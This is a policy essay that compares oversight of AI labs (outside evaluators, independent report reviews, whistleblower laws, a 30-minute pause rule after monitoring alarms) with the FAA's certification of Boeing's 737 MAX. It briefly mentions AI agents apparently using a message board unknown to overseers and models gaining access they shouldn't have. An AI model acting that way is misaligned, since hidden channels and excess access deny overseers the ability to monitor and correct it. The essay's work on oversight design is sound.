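In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI then made a similar commitment, according to *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, an article on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. Private and nonprofit organizations would examine OpenAI's models during training, internal use and public release, in parallel evaluations that might last weeks or months. These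 organizations would assess the company's safety cases, its most important safeguards and its models' dangerous abilities, and investigate serious incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

Outside evaluators who are present during an AI model's development could address a problem that the FAA never solved at Boeing. They can see test results before the company summarizes them, while there is still time to change the model, and they don't need a good performance review from the head of the product.

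OpenAI's conditions are less encouraging. The company and the evaluators would agree on the scope of each request, and access would be "proportionate" and subject to legal, security and intellectual property limits. Some limits are unavoidable because a detailed description of a model's ability to make weapons is dangerous. But the FAA could inspect Boeing's premises and records at any time, while an outside evaluator needs the company's permission. An evaluator that relies on AI companies for most of its income would also have some of the conflict of interest that the representative had.

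Anthropic has tried to keep the reviewers of its Risk Reports independent. A reviewing organization may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers may not have relatives, romantic partners or housemates there. Reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation, and they may publish their disagreements. However, Anthropic commits to a full review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, and they may finish after the board and the Trust have seen the report. Anthropic is trying to move the review earlier.

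A separate annual review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. The difference matters because, according to the Special Committee that examined the MAX, Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process.

California's act protects employees who work on the most serious AI risks if they tell the state's attorney general about a specific and substantial danger, even when the company has broken no rule. In this respect it is stronger than the protections Congress gave aircraft engineers, which depend on an alleged violation. The EU's AI Act is closer to the American aviation law because it extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report infringements of the act. Neither AI law provides an official to check in regularly with safety specialists about their work, as the FAA's advisers are supposed to do with representatives.

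The agreements with the attorneys general may be a more practical check on OpenAI. The company must publish an annual report on its mission, and it could use the report to disclose when the Safety and Security Committee delayed a model and what staff the committee has. The agreements also require the nonprofit to have, by late October 2026, at least two directors who sit only on its board. In September, Not For Private Gain counted one, Kolter. The other directors had duties to both the nonprofit and the company it was supposed to oversee.

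### What Boeing's experience suggests

AI companies could require specialists to report certain results to someone outside the management chain, such as a board committee, an outside evaluator or a regulator. Boeing's representatives had no such duty, and those who knew about the 10-second simulator result did not tell the FAA.

Without limits, the reports would overwhelm whoever received them. The FAA's small Boeing office could hardly have read reports from every representative, and part-time directors without staff would manage even fewer. The duty would have to cover only a short list of events, such as a model gaining access it shouldn't have, or a result that the company's own testers consider catastrophic. A short list will miss something, but it would still have covered the 10-second result and, if someone had understood it, the message board that OpenAI's agents were using in May.

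Boeing's experience also suggests that the people responsible for a product should not control the pay and promotion of its safety specialists. Boeing's 2021 reorganization only partly made this change. An AI company could have its board, or an executive who is not responsible for releasing models, set the pay of the staff who test them.

The strongest argument against separating safety staff from developers is that expertise would be lost. People who understand a new model usually learned about it by helping to build it, and a separate group may receive information late or not know what to ask. The outside panel found a similar problem at Boeing, where some representatives and other engineers had become reluctant to discuss compliance with each other. So it seems better to give testers separate careers than separate offices. They can work beside the engineers as long as the engineers don't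 write their performance reviews. OpenAI has done almost the opposite with its Safety Advisory Group, whose members are company leaders. They know a great deal about the company's models, but some may also have reasons to want them released.

A company could also set its standard before it knows the result. The Changed Product Rule did this for the MAX by tying the standard to the date of Boeing's application. An AI company could commit to judging each model by the thresholds in force when training began. The company could tighten them at any time but relax them only for later models.

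Anthropic's experience is the counterargument. The company found that specific lists of future safeguards were too rigid, and early thresholds turned out to measure the wrong things. The MAX also shows the risk of outdated standards, since parts of it had to meet only rules from the 1960s. It can also be hard to tell whether a change makes a threshold stricter, as with Anthropic's July revision. Someone other than the company's management would have to decide. The Trust could do this at Anthropic if its consent were required, and the Safety and Security Committee could do it at OpenAI.

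Companies could also make stopping the default while work is under way. Refusing is harder once a company has spent the money, as with the 787 wings that Boeing built without copper foil, and training a large model is expensive. In August, OpenAI adopted a rule that puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. According to Help Net Security, when the company's monitoring system reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

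The monitoring such a rule requires adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored activity. If most alarms are false, employees who have to clear them in half an hour will become quick at finding innocent explanations. OpenAI's competitors may also gain from each pause. These problems are good reasons to measure how often alarms are false and to have someone outside the team check a sample of the alarms the team dismissed. They do less to justify leaving the decision to the people in the biggest hurry, because the advice that stopping "was not required" came before a crime against another company.

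Finally, companies could record every formal objection, whether management accepted it, and what later happened to the person who made it. A list of delayed models would not show whether anyone had suffered for objecting, just as the FAA's comparison of inspection findings at Boeing could not show this.

If only a dozen people can object, publishing even anonymous figures on objections may reveal who objected, and managers might discourage formal objections to keep the numbers low. Publishing the details could also reveal how to misuse a model. The company could publish only totals covering several years and give the full record to an outside evaluator or to directors who have no stake in the release. The evaluator or directors could then ask the people who objected whether they would do so again.
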